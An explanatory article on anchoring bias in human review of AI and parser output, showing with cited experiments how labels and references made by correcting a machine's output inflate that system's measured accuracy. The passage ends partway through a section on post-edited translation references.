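# Anchoring in human review of AI output and its effect on automated grading

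## What is anchoring, and where does it enter the grading of AI systems?

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift toward a value the judge saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers. It matters for evaluating AI because people who check an AI system's work can often see a machine's verdict while deciding on their own.

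Suppose a company wants to know how many of its chatbot's answers to medical questions are correct. There are too many for people to read, so a language model marks each one correct or incorrect. To check these marks, the company shows a nurse 1,000 of the answers, each with the model's mark beside it. The nurse can confirm or change each mark, and changes 60. The company treats the nurse's final marks as the truth and reports that the model's marks are 94% accurate. An unknown part of that 94% is due only to the nurse seeing the model's mark first.

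A language model that grades the output of AI systems is an automated grader, and the practice is often called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model). *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes how such graders score outputs for content moderation and for training other models on people's preferences, and how they decide whether a draft goes back for another revision. Scoring a system usually requires a reference, also called a gold standard, which is the label, answer or list of facts that counts as correct. One check on a reference is inter-annotator agreement, or how often different people give the same label to the same item. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that this agreement indicates how hard a task is and helps to estimate the best performance one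 can expect of a machine. If two linguists agree on 95% of the words in a text, it makes little sense to expect a program to match one of them on 99%.

### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

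People can anchor on a number they calculate themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. The first few multiplications give a larger number in the falling sequence, and the students apparently stayed close to whatever they had reached.

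The anchoring index measures the strength of the effect by dividing the difference between the two groups' median estimates by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel experiment, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the measure in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They first had a separate group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates so that the anchors for different questions were equally extreme. Their mean index was 0.49. The online experiment in *Fooling with facts* (2019) produced a higher index, 0.61, probably because its anchors were hints about past values of the quantity and so were relevant to the answer.

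The finding has held up well. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, respondents who were first asked whether the United Nations had more or fewer than 65 African members guessed 48 on average, while those asked about 12 guessed 26. The anchoring index, calculated from means instead of medians, is 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.74 for the height of the tallest redwood, with anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stays large after a correction for publication bias. Results vary enormously, though, and effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, was on a different scale from the estimate, or merely happened to be nearby. Anchoring is also less certain for preferences than for facts. *The robustness of anchoring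 effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts robust results on the classic estimation tasks with inconsistent ones for what people would pay for a product.

Unlike a random number, a grader's mark concerns the item under review, is on the same scale, and comes from a system chosen because it is supposed to be good at the task. So the conditions that weaken anchoring in the laboratory are mostly missing. It is doubtful that financial incentives would reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller effects, but it compares studies that differed in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied such conditions directly and found that incentives had little or no effect. People who thought they knew more about the subject anchored less.

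### From estimates to labels

The anchoring index compares groups. To see how far a single person moves, researchers ask for an estimate, show the person some advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is then

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60 points, sees that a program gave it 80, and settles on 70. The teacher's weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the teacher ignored the program, 1 if the teacher copied its score, and negative if the teacher went below 60.

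Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite 0.5 as the rational weight for advice that is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, since averaging two such estimates cancels part of the error in each. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In the second round, the experts gave their own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Such averages can hide large differences between people. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors gave the AI's recommendation a mean weight of 0.41, but 77 of them did not revise at all, and the mean among those who did was 0.51.

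A mark of "correct" or "incorrect" leaves no halfway point to move to. Here the useful quantity is the adoption rate: of all the items on which the reviewer would have disagreed with the machine if left alone, the share that the reviewer settles in the machine's favour. Call it r, and let A be the share of items on which the two would have agreed without any review. Then

agreement after review = A + r(1 − A).

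Suppose the nurse, working alone, would have given the same mark as the model to 740 of the 1,000 answers and a different mark to the other 260. The nurse changed only 60 of the model's marks, and so accepted 200 that the nurse would not have given alone. This makes r 200/260, or about 0.77. The formula then gives 0.74 + 0.77 × 0.26 = 0.94, which matches the company's figure. It assumes that seeing the model's mark never leads the nurse to reject a mark the nurse would have given alone. If that does happen, r is a net figure, with shifts away from the model's marks subtracted from shifts toward them.

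The reviewed marks alone don't determine r, because sixty changes in 1,000 could also occur if the nurse ignored the model's marks and independently agreed with them 94% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires independent labels from people who haven't seen the machine's answer. The nearest measure in earlier research is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. It requires a first answer, which a reviewer who sees the model's mark from the start never gives.

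### Why a first value pulls

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the value they have seen and adjust too little from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe a later version of this idea as a loop. A person checks whether the starting value seems plausible, shifts it a little if it does not, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor.

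If anchoring works this way, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. But the test had weaknesses. In the first study, the hurried group spent less than half as long on the task as the others but hardly reported feeling more time pressure. Two of the four studies found no anchoring at all, so they couldn't show whether time pressure changes it. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present model but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising account.

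A second explanation, the selective accessibility model, is about memory. As Bahník and Strack (2016) summarise it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and people then base their estimate on that information. In grading, a reader who has just seen the word "correct" might notice what is right about an answer. But the model has done poorly in laboratory tests. Harris and colleagues failed to replicate *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* in 2019, the only attempt listed in FORRT's public record of replications. The preregistered metastudy also found patterns that fit adjustment better than selective memory.

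People may also move toward the anchor because it contains useful information. The metastudy found that less informative anchors have less effect, as one would expect if people were responding sensibly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises the same possibility for language models, since following the anchor is arguably rational when a question concerns an invented quantity and the prompt contains no other information. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the machine more weight under a ten-second countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without one), and it is reasonable to rely more on a decent adviser when time is short. Reasonable updating cannot explain the wheel of fortune result, because that number carried no information, but it may explain much of the anchoring that occurs when an automated grader is right most of the time.

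### A label can be accurate without being independent

When reviewers are being reasonable, anchoring may well not harm the accuracy of the labels, but this is the worst case for testing the grader.

Suppose the model marks 90% of the 1,000 answers correctly, the nurse alone would mark 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right on 720 answers and both wrong on 20, which gives the 740 agreements from before. Of the 260 disagreements, the model is right in 180 and the nurse in 80. A nurse who knew these odds and found no further clue in the answer itself would do best to accept the model's mark every time. This would raise the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 90%, but the model would score 100% when tested against them. It would also score 100% if it were right only 60% of the time and the nurse still accepted every mark.

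The nurse in the example resisted in 60 cases. If the nurse conceded the other 200 at the same rate whether the model was right or wrong, the reviewed labels are about 88% accurate, clearly better than the nurse's own. Yet the company reports 94% for a model whose true accuracy is 90%. Grading against the nurse's unaided marks would also have given the wrong figure, 74%, because the nurse's mistakes would count against the model. Having several nurses work separately can remedy this, since a majority vote removes most of their individual mistakes. But if they have all seen the model's mark, they will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and a majority vote will leave those in place.

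Something similar happened to the pathologists. With the AI's help, their estimates came closer to the reference values. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of 560 assessments, an expert crossed the 25% threshold that matters for a certain genetic test to agree with the AI, and more of these changes overturned a correct judgement (38) than corrected a wrong one (29). No group made the second round of estimates without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation in the experts' judgement. Because the AI had influenced the second-round estimates, nobody could use them to measure how good it was.

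### Framing and automation bias

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how the same matter is presented. In a later experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Kapetanovic and colleagues retell, most people favoured a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives over an identical one described as letting 400 die. The two descriptions contain the same facts, whereas a grader's mark adds a verdict, and anchoring is the pull toward that verdict. Framing and anchoring often occur together in practice. For example, a form that asks the nurse to "confirm" each mark frames the task and also supplies an anchor.

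Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion, or to miss what it leaves out, because it came from a machine. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. They treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias, and to an observer, errors of commission look just like anchoring. But anchoring does not require trust in machines. Berzak and colleagues did not tell their reviewers whether the labels they saw came from a program or a person, and the reviewers still drifted toward the program's labels. Errors of omission differ from anchoring because there is no value to drift toward. If a machine-written list of facts lacks an important one, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

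The measures differ too. Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 overturned judgements divided by all 560 of the pathologists' assessments. An adoption rate divides only by the cases where the reviewer would otherwise have disagreed, so it can be high even when the rate of automation bias is low.

### Four ways in

Anchoring most often enters the grading of AI systems through labels. Many projects use pre-annotation, in which a program fills in the labels and people correct them. The corrected labels end up closer to the program's than labels people assign from scratch, and this also holds when the program is a language model.

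References are vulnerable to anchoring too. An expert who corrects a machine's draft of an answer, or of the facts a good answer should contain, keeps much of the draft. If developers then use the corrected version to score the system that wrote the draft, or a closely related one, the scoring is circular because the standard comes partly from the system's own output. Berzak and colleagues note that linguists have often built gold standards by correcting the output of automatic tools.

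The nurse's case is an example of anchoring in tests of the grader itself, which treat the reviewed marks as correct when checking the grader's original marks. Inter-annotator agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because two nurses who both accept whatever the model proposes will agree with each other perfectly.

Finally, anchoring can enter grading without any human involvement. An automated grader's prompt may contain an earlier score, such as a tag on a revised draft, a label from a previous stage of the pipeline, or the result of the model's own last self-assessment. Language models can anchor on these scores too, and some models do so far more than others.

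## How far do reviewers move toward the machine's labels and categories?

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared reviewed labels with independent ones, using crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The figures below come from the preprint, which reports 410 participants; the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics reports 350.

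The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and the help people had found during the pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook that defined 20 labels for themes such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". A quote could receive several labels or none. In each condition, five people labelled every quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Each participant worked in only one condition and usually labelled 20 quotes.

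The control group saw no suggestions. Everyone else saw the labels that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had chosen for the quote. Some saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", some in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and some as coloured highlights on the answer form.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five people gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, a majority gave 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share that all five gave rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest with the highlights. The adoption rate, meaning the share of proposed labels that the majority gave but would otherwise have left out, was (0.81 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.68, at the lower end and about 0.78 at the upper end. These rates cover only labels that GPT-4 proposed, so they don't show how often people failed to add a label that it had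 missed.

When a proposed label influences every reviewer, the majority vote can also shift more than the individual votes do. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of choosing the label, at least three of them choose it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, the majority chooses it 84% of the time. A shift of 25 percentage points per person could therefore produce roughly what Schroeder and colleagues found, although this calculation wrongly treats all labels as equally difficult.

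### What happens to the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of majority labels as references for scoring GPT-4. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose people working alone find a theme in 10 quotes, and the model finds it in 20, including 8 of those 10. The model's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 score is 0.53. Now suppose people who can see the model's labels accept 6 of its 12 extra quotes and change nothing else. The reference grows to 16 quotes, the model has found 14 of them, and its F1 score rises to 0.78.

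The actual increase was even larger. GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when a separate group reviewed its suggestions. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons. The increase varied by label. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support" but only from 0.45 to 0.55 for "Unmet community needs", and it did not change for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it was already 0.81.

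Crowd workers showed only low to medium agreement with one another on these themes, and their individual errors lower the score of any model compared with them, so 0.47 shouldn't be treated as GPT-4's true score. The two models matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the crowd. They may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, or they may have shared a reading of the themes that people don't have. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labelled quotes from the conversations, and comparing the models' labels with theirs might help decide between these explanations. The score of 0.79 can't help, because the model helped make the labels it is based on.

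The participants showed little sign that the suggestions had influenced them. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident when they had suggestions. They rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "very" helpful, and the ratings were about the same when the heading disclosed that an AI had made them. Schroeder and colleagues also included check questions, which people with suggestions failed no more often than people without. These questions used quotes on which nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed, so they could detect inattention but could hardly detect a change of mind on a debatable quote.

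The suggestions also didn't save time, contrary to the registered hypothesis. People spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question in which they rated the suggestions. A partial replication with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and a codebook of 41 labels also found no time savings.

### Experts move too

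Crowd workers may have little reason to defend their own reading of a text. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied experts instead, who assigned topics to transcripts about AI policy in India. Their agreement with the model was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The formula for the adoption rate gives

r = (0.715 − 0.439) / (1 − 0.439) ≈ 0.49.

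The experts thus adopted the model's label in about half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. This calculation assumes that, without suggestions, they would have agreed with the model as often on these transcripts as they did on the ones they labelled alone. It also treats the percentages as shares of separate decisions, each of which either matches the model's or does not. We cannot tell from this rate whether the experts gave way mainly where the model was right.

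A follow-up study with two of the same authors produced a similar result. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned topics to improvement plans written by school principals in Missouri. Agreement with the model rose from 54.6% to 73.4% when the analysts saw its suggestions. In a further condition with an explicit warning about anchoring and an instruction to be sceptical, agreement was 71.4%.

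| Experiment | What the percentages measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Share of GPT-4's proposed labels that a majority of five crowd workers also gave | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |
| Choi and colleagues | Experts' agreement with the model | 43.9% | 71.5% | 0.49 |
| Akter and colleagues | Analysts' agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 0.41 |
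| Akter and colleagues, with a warning | Analysts' agreement with the model | 54.6% | 71.4% | 0.37 |

The first row describes majorities rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that crowd workers are more suggestible than experts. In the calculation above, each person's chance of choosing a proposed label rises from 45% to 70%, which gives an individual adoption rate of 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45. This is close to the experts' rates.

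The analysts also agreed more with each other when they had suggestions. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.57 without suggestions and 0.71 with them. As with the two nurses, higher agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels are more reliable.

### Reviewers also inherit the categories

In the cases so far, the list of possible labels was fixed, and the machine could influence only which of them people chose. It can also influence what goes on the list. Choi and colleagues found that analysts who saw a model's proposed topics ended up with a different list from those who did not.

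In the study of school plans, the six analysts read 11 plans and listed their topics before assigning any. Two worked alone, two received the model's list first, and two received it with the warning. Each pair then agreed on a list. The model had proposed 8 topics. The pair without its help produced 15, most of them more specific, while the pair with the model's list produced 8 and the pair with the warning 11. Oddly, the warned pair's list had the most in common with the model's, sharing 7 topics, against 3 for the pair given the list without the warning. With two people in each condition, these differences may come from the individuals. But those who had seen the model's list generally produced fewer and broader topics, as one would expect from anchoring.

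All six analysts then met for an hour and settled on 13 topics. Five of these were missing from the model's list altogether, including attendance and classroom environment. In other cases the model had one broad topic where the analysts wanted several. For example, its "Student Assessment and Achievement" covered both "Academic Assessments" and "Academic Goals". The analysts also dropped two of the model's topics, "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", because they were too broad to be useful.

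Reviewing labels one at a time would not have fixed the model's list. Even if a person correctly judges every time whether "Student Assessment and Achievement" applies to a paragraph, the results will not distinguish a school that sets goals from one that only plans tests. The adoption rate doesn't capture this loss because the available labels can't record the distinction. The same problem could arise when reviewers evaluate AI systems using a model's list of error types. If the list has no category for answers that are true but misleading, reviewers may approve every label and such answers will never appear in the totals.

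### How common a theme appears to be

Researchers often label texts to count something. In the New York conversations, the independent majority found only 4 quotes in which a speaker mentioned basing a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motivations in the codebook. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, the majority found 19, which tied the theme for second place among those motivations. A health department planning its messages around these counts might reasonably publish more statistics if it used the second count but not if it used the first.

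Akter and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between conditions in the frequency of any of their 13 topics, and they conclude that the analysts were not relying on the model too heavily. This result is compatible with strong anchoring, however, because adopting a model's labels changes the totals only when the model uses a label more or less often than people do. If a person and a model each find a topic in 20 of 100 paragraphs but agree on only 10 of them, the person can adopt all of the model's labels and still have a total of 20.

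The experiment was also too small to rule out a shift. The gap between people and model was widest for attendance, which the analysts found in 31% of passages when working alone and the model found in about 19%. With the model's suggestions, the analysts found it in 27%. The standard error on that change is nearly 7 percentage points, so only a change of about 13 points would have been statistically significant. Copying the model completely would have produced a change of about 12. Everyone in this part of the study used the list of 13 topics that the analysts had agreed on after their discussion, so the result doesn't show what happens when reviewers work with the model's own categories.

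The same people can label differently when they correct a model's output than when they work alone. In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about housing for the writer's level of concern, the factors affecting affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. The annotators first worked without help and later corrected a language model's pre-annotations. In the later round, they agreed with one another much more, and both the frequencies of the labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly. The change in combinations suggests that the annotators had begun to connect the themes differently, not just to use some of them more.

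The unassisted round came first, so practice might account for some of the extra agreement. Differences between the comments in the two rounds are a less likely explanation, since the model's own labels showed no similar shift. Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose of the labels. Convergence is welcome when annotators would otherwise differ because one misread a comment, but if a renter and a landlord interpret the same complaint differently, it removes information from a dataset meant to represent both.

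### Cases with little movement

The effect was small in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "ironic" or "trustworthy". Two annotators reviewed the model's labels for 40 texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they then worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to reviewing the model's labels for another 160 texts.

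The paper gives no exact figures for the blind condition. If agreement with the model had fallen from 75% to 70%, the adoption rate would be 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, far below the rates in the table. That would be encouraging for human review, but two people and 40 texts are too few to establish it. Even a small effect could matter for the final comparison, where the model's agreement with the annotators was 0.80 and 0.82 on a measure calculated in the same way as F1. The annotators appear to have chosen the labels used for these scores after seeing the model's, so the scores are better read as upper limits.

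A pilot study of video labelling is harder to reconcile with a strong pull toward the machine's labels. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo asked 18 people to mark where events began and ended and to label them as, for instance, normal or abnormal. Pre-annotation reduced the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with each other, but their agreement with a human consensus stayed at about 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly standardised the boundaries of events. This is plausible because the exact second at which an event begins is often arbitrary, and people may accept the machine's choice of boundary while still deciding for themselves what happened. But some people may still have moved toward the machine's labels, since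 average agreement with the consensus could stay the same if some labels moved closer to it and others moved away.

### What remains uncertain

No experiment described here gave crowd workers and experts the same texts and suggestions. The experts' adoption rates of 0.4 to 0.5 make it unlikely that expertise eliminates anchoring, but they come from a handful of people applying topics to policy and school documents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know the speakers, or who will have to defend the conclusions to them, might resist more, and that reviewers paid differently might approve suggestions faster.

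The tasks were also mostly subjective. When a quote could plausibly support several themes, a reviewer has little reason to reject a reasonable suggestion, and accepting it isn't clearly an error. Factual tasks may weaken anchoring, since a reviewer who can look up the answer is better placed to reject a wrong suggestion, but they evidently don't prevent it. The pathologists were estimating a quantity with a definite value and moved nearly halfway to the AI's estimate, and linguists who correct a program's grammatical analyses also drift toward the program's version.

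Schroeder and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and current models are much more capable. On tasks with clear answers, a better model should agree with careful people more often before any review, leaving fewer labels on which reviewers could move toward it. If unaided agreement were 90% and the adoption rate stayed at 0.49, review would raise agreement to only about 95%, a gain of 5 points compared with 28 among Choi's experts. But the adoption rate could rise, because people who have learned that a model is usually right could accept more of its remaining errors, and those errors may also be harder to spot. At an adoption rate of 0.8, agreement after review would be 98%, and only a fifth of the original disagreements would still be visible.

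## Does a reference made by correcting one system's output favour that system?

Labels that people had reviewed raised GPT-4's score in the experiment with vaccine quotes. If such labels raised every system's score equally, a developer could still use them to pick the best system. Berzak and colleagues tested whether the increase is equal, using two programs that analyse grammar.

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each word, the parsers in this experiment identify the word it depends on, called its head, and the relation between the two. In "She reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object.

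### Three references for the same sentences

Five students with a major or minor in linguistics annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They had trained for two months and then spent five months analysing sentences of this kind, so they were unusually well prepared.

The five students were randomly assigned roles for each sentence. One analysed it from scratch and a second corrected that analysis, which produced the human reference. A third corrected the output of a program called the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of another, the RBG parser. The fifth took part only in a later test of quality. Reviewers had to delete a mark beside every word whose analysis they approved, so they couldn't accept an analysis just by overlooking it.

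Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three references using the labelled attachment score, which is the percentage of words for which a parser gives the same head and relation as the reference.

| Reference | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

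The parsers score almost the same against the human reference. Each one leads when the reference is its own corrected output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5. A team that built its reference by correcting one parser's output would therefore conclude that this parser was clearly better. The pattern also held for versions of the sentences without the learners' mistakes.

Each parser's score also rises on the reference made from its rival's output, which is harder to notice because it doesn't change which parser scores higher. RBG gains 2.8 points on the reference made by correcting Turbo's output, although the reviewers never saw RBG's. The two parsers were trained on the same analysed sentences and agreed on 87% of words, so a reviewer who approved Turbo's answer was usually approving RBG's too.

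On average, a parser scored 6.35 points higher when the reference came from its own output instead of a person's. It would have gained 2.47 of those points even if the reference had come from the other parser's output, so the remaining 3.88 are bias specific to that system. The 2.47 points are bias shared by both parsers, which would mislead anyone judging how good parsers are in general. Adding a third parser of the same kind would not reveal this shared bias.

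The adoption rate formula can be applied here if the score against the human reference is used as the agreement without review. It gives 0.39 for Turbo and 0.32 for RBG, and 0.49 for both on parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on). These rates are similar to those of the experts who assigned topics to policy documents, even though grammatical analysis has detailed written rules.

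### Which reference was better?

The human reference could be wrong, so wherever the references disagreed, the fifth student ranked the competing analyses by quality without knowing where they came from.

The judges tended to prefer the human reference. On relations, they chose it over the corrected Turbo output in 61.5% of 439 disagreements and over the corrected RBG output in 57.7% of 440. These modest majorities hide a large difference between two kinds of approval.

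In some cases, a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers gave and that also differed from the human reference. The judges preferred the human analysis in about 80% of these cases. In others, both parsers gave the approved answer and the human reference had something else. Here the judges preferred the human analysis only 52% of the time, which is hardly different from tossing a coin. (For heads it was 58%, a small but statistically significant preference.)

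For relations, the reviewers approved 217 answers that only one parser gave. The judges considered the human analysis better in 172 of these cases and worse in 45. The reviewers also approved 415 answers that the parsers shared, and the judges considered the human analysis better in 214 and worse in 201. Approving the single-parser answers therefore made the reference worse by a net 127 relations, while approving the shared answers, which were almost twice as numerous, made it worse by 13.

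This is probably because two parsers trained on the same material but built differently seldom make the same random mistake. An answer that only one of them gives is often a mistake of this kind. When both give the same answer, they have probably learned a real regularity, or the sentence allows two reasonable analyses. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review only analyses that several parsers agree on.

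Much of the 2.47-point shared bias may come from answers that are as good as the human ones, so scores against the human reference may have been somewhat too low for both parsers. But the system-specific bias comes largely from errors that reviewers let through.

### The older case for pre-annotation

For decades, linguists had good reason to think that correcting a program's output improved their data. The main evidence came from the Penn Treebank, several million words of American English that became the standard material for training and testing parsers. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes an experiment from the start of the project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics marked the part of speech of every word in four texts by hand, then corrected a program's marks in four others.

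Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, against 44 for annotating from scratch. Agreement between annotators rose from 92.8% to 96.5%. The 96.5% excludes a text with many chemical formulas, for which the annotators had no rule; with that text included, agreement was 95.9%. The error rate also fell, from 5.4% to 4.0%.

The rise in agreement could be anchoring, since all four annotators corrected the same marks. The fall in errors is better evidence, but it depends on the benchmark. Marcus and colleagues made the benchmark by converting and correcting the existing marks in the Brown Corpus, an older collection, and the program had learned from Brown Corpus material. A pattern the program had learned there could have remained in the benchmark and counted as correct. The annotators also did all their manual work first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected.

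A more recent experiment avoids the problem of practice. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators analyse Czech sentences in eight sets of 1,250 words. For every set, one pair started from scratch and the other corrected a parser's output, and the pairs kept swapping roles. When they had no other aids, the annotators reached a labelled attachment score of 95.0 by correcting and 94.5 from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Chance-corrected agreement on the relations was 0.99 when correcting and 0.96 from scratch. Working from scratch took nearly 1.7 times as long.

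The American students' corrected parses were worse than the human ones, but the Czech annotators' were not. One possible reason is that the Czech annotators started from better drafts. Their parser had scored about 91 in earlier tests, while Turbo and RBG scored about 82 on the learners' essays, so reviewers of the learner English had about twice as many errors to catch.

The amount of human work differed too. Two people worked on each sentence of Berzak and colleagues' human reference, but only one worked on each corrected parse. The second person changed the analysis of about 5% of the words, which may partly explain why the human reference was better. Marcus and colleagues and Mikulová and colleagues compared one person working from scratch with one person correcting, which is closer to the choice a project with a fixed budget faces. But the extra round can't explain why each parser scored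 higher on the reference made from its own output, because both of those references had only one round of human work.

How each study set its standard of quality may also matter. Mikulová and colleagues compared all four annotations of each set, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled the differences. Two of the four annotations had started from the parser's output. If both of those annotators accepted the same parser error, it appeared in two annotations, whereas an independent annotator's mistake would usually have appeared in only one. Berzak and colleagues' judges compared analyses without knowing their sources, which is probably the fairer test, although the judges came from the same small group of students as the annotators.

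The conflict is therefore about quality. Neither Marcus and colleagues nor Mikulová and colleagues compared two systems on a corrected reference, so their results don't count against the finding that such a reference favours its own system. Two references can be equally accurate even if one of them strongly favours a system. Suppose parsers A and B each analyse 91 of 100 words correctly, and two references are each right on 95. If the first reference's errors are unrelated to either parser's, both parsers match it on about 86 words. If the second reference's five errors are all mistakes by parser A that a reviewer failed to correct, A matches it on 96 words. Assuming B's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, B still matches it on about 86.

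The same problem may affect the Penn Treebank. Berzak and colleagues had students analyse 300 of its newspaper sentences from scratch, with a separate reviewer for each analysis, and the analyses agreed on the part of speech for 95.65% of words. Yet programs had been scoring above 97% on the treebank's standard test for more than a decade. Perhaps the programs had become more consistent than trained people. They could also have learned machine-made patterns that people working from scratch would not reproduce, because both their training text and the test's reference were made by correcting a program's output.

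### Translations made by editing a machine's draft

A machine's draft can influence a corrected translation more than a corrected grammatical analysis, because a sentence has many acceptable translations while a word has only a few plausible analyses. An editor who corrects a machine translation, which translators call post-editing, can remove every error and still leave most of the wording in place.

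Developers often score a translation system by how closely its output matches a human translation. BLEU, a common measure, counts the short sequences of words the two share and gives a score from 0 to 100. Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016), in *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, used BLEU to compare four systems. Two were statistical, having learned from existing translations, and two followed rules written by people. Professional translators edited each system's output, and every edited version served as a reference for all four systems.

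| Reference | Statistical A | Statistical B | Rule-based A | Rule-based B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited output of statistical A | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Edited output of statistical B | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Edited output of rule-based A | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Edited output of rule-based B | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Independent translation | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

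Every system scores highest against its own edited output, and by much wider margins than the parsers did. Systems also do better against the edited output of their own type. Statistical A scores 27.8 against the edited output of the other statistical system but only about 22 against that of the rule-based ones.

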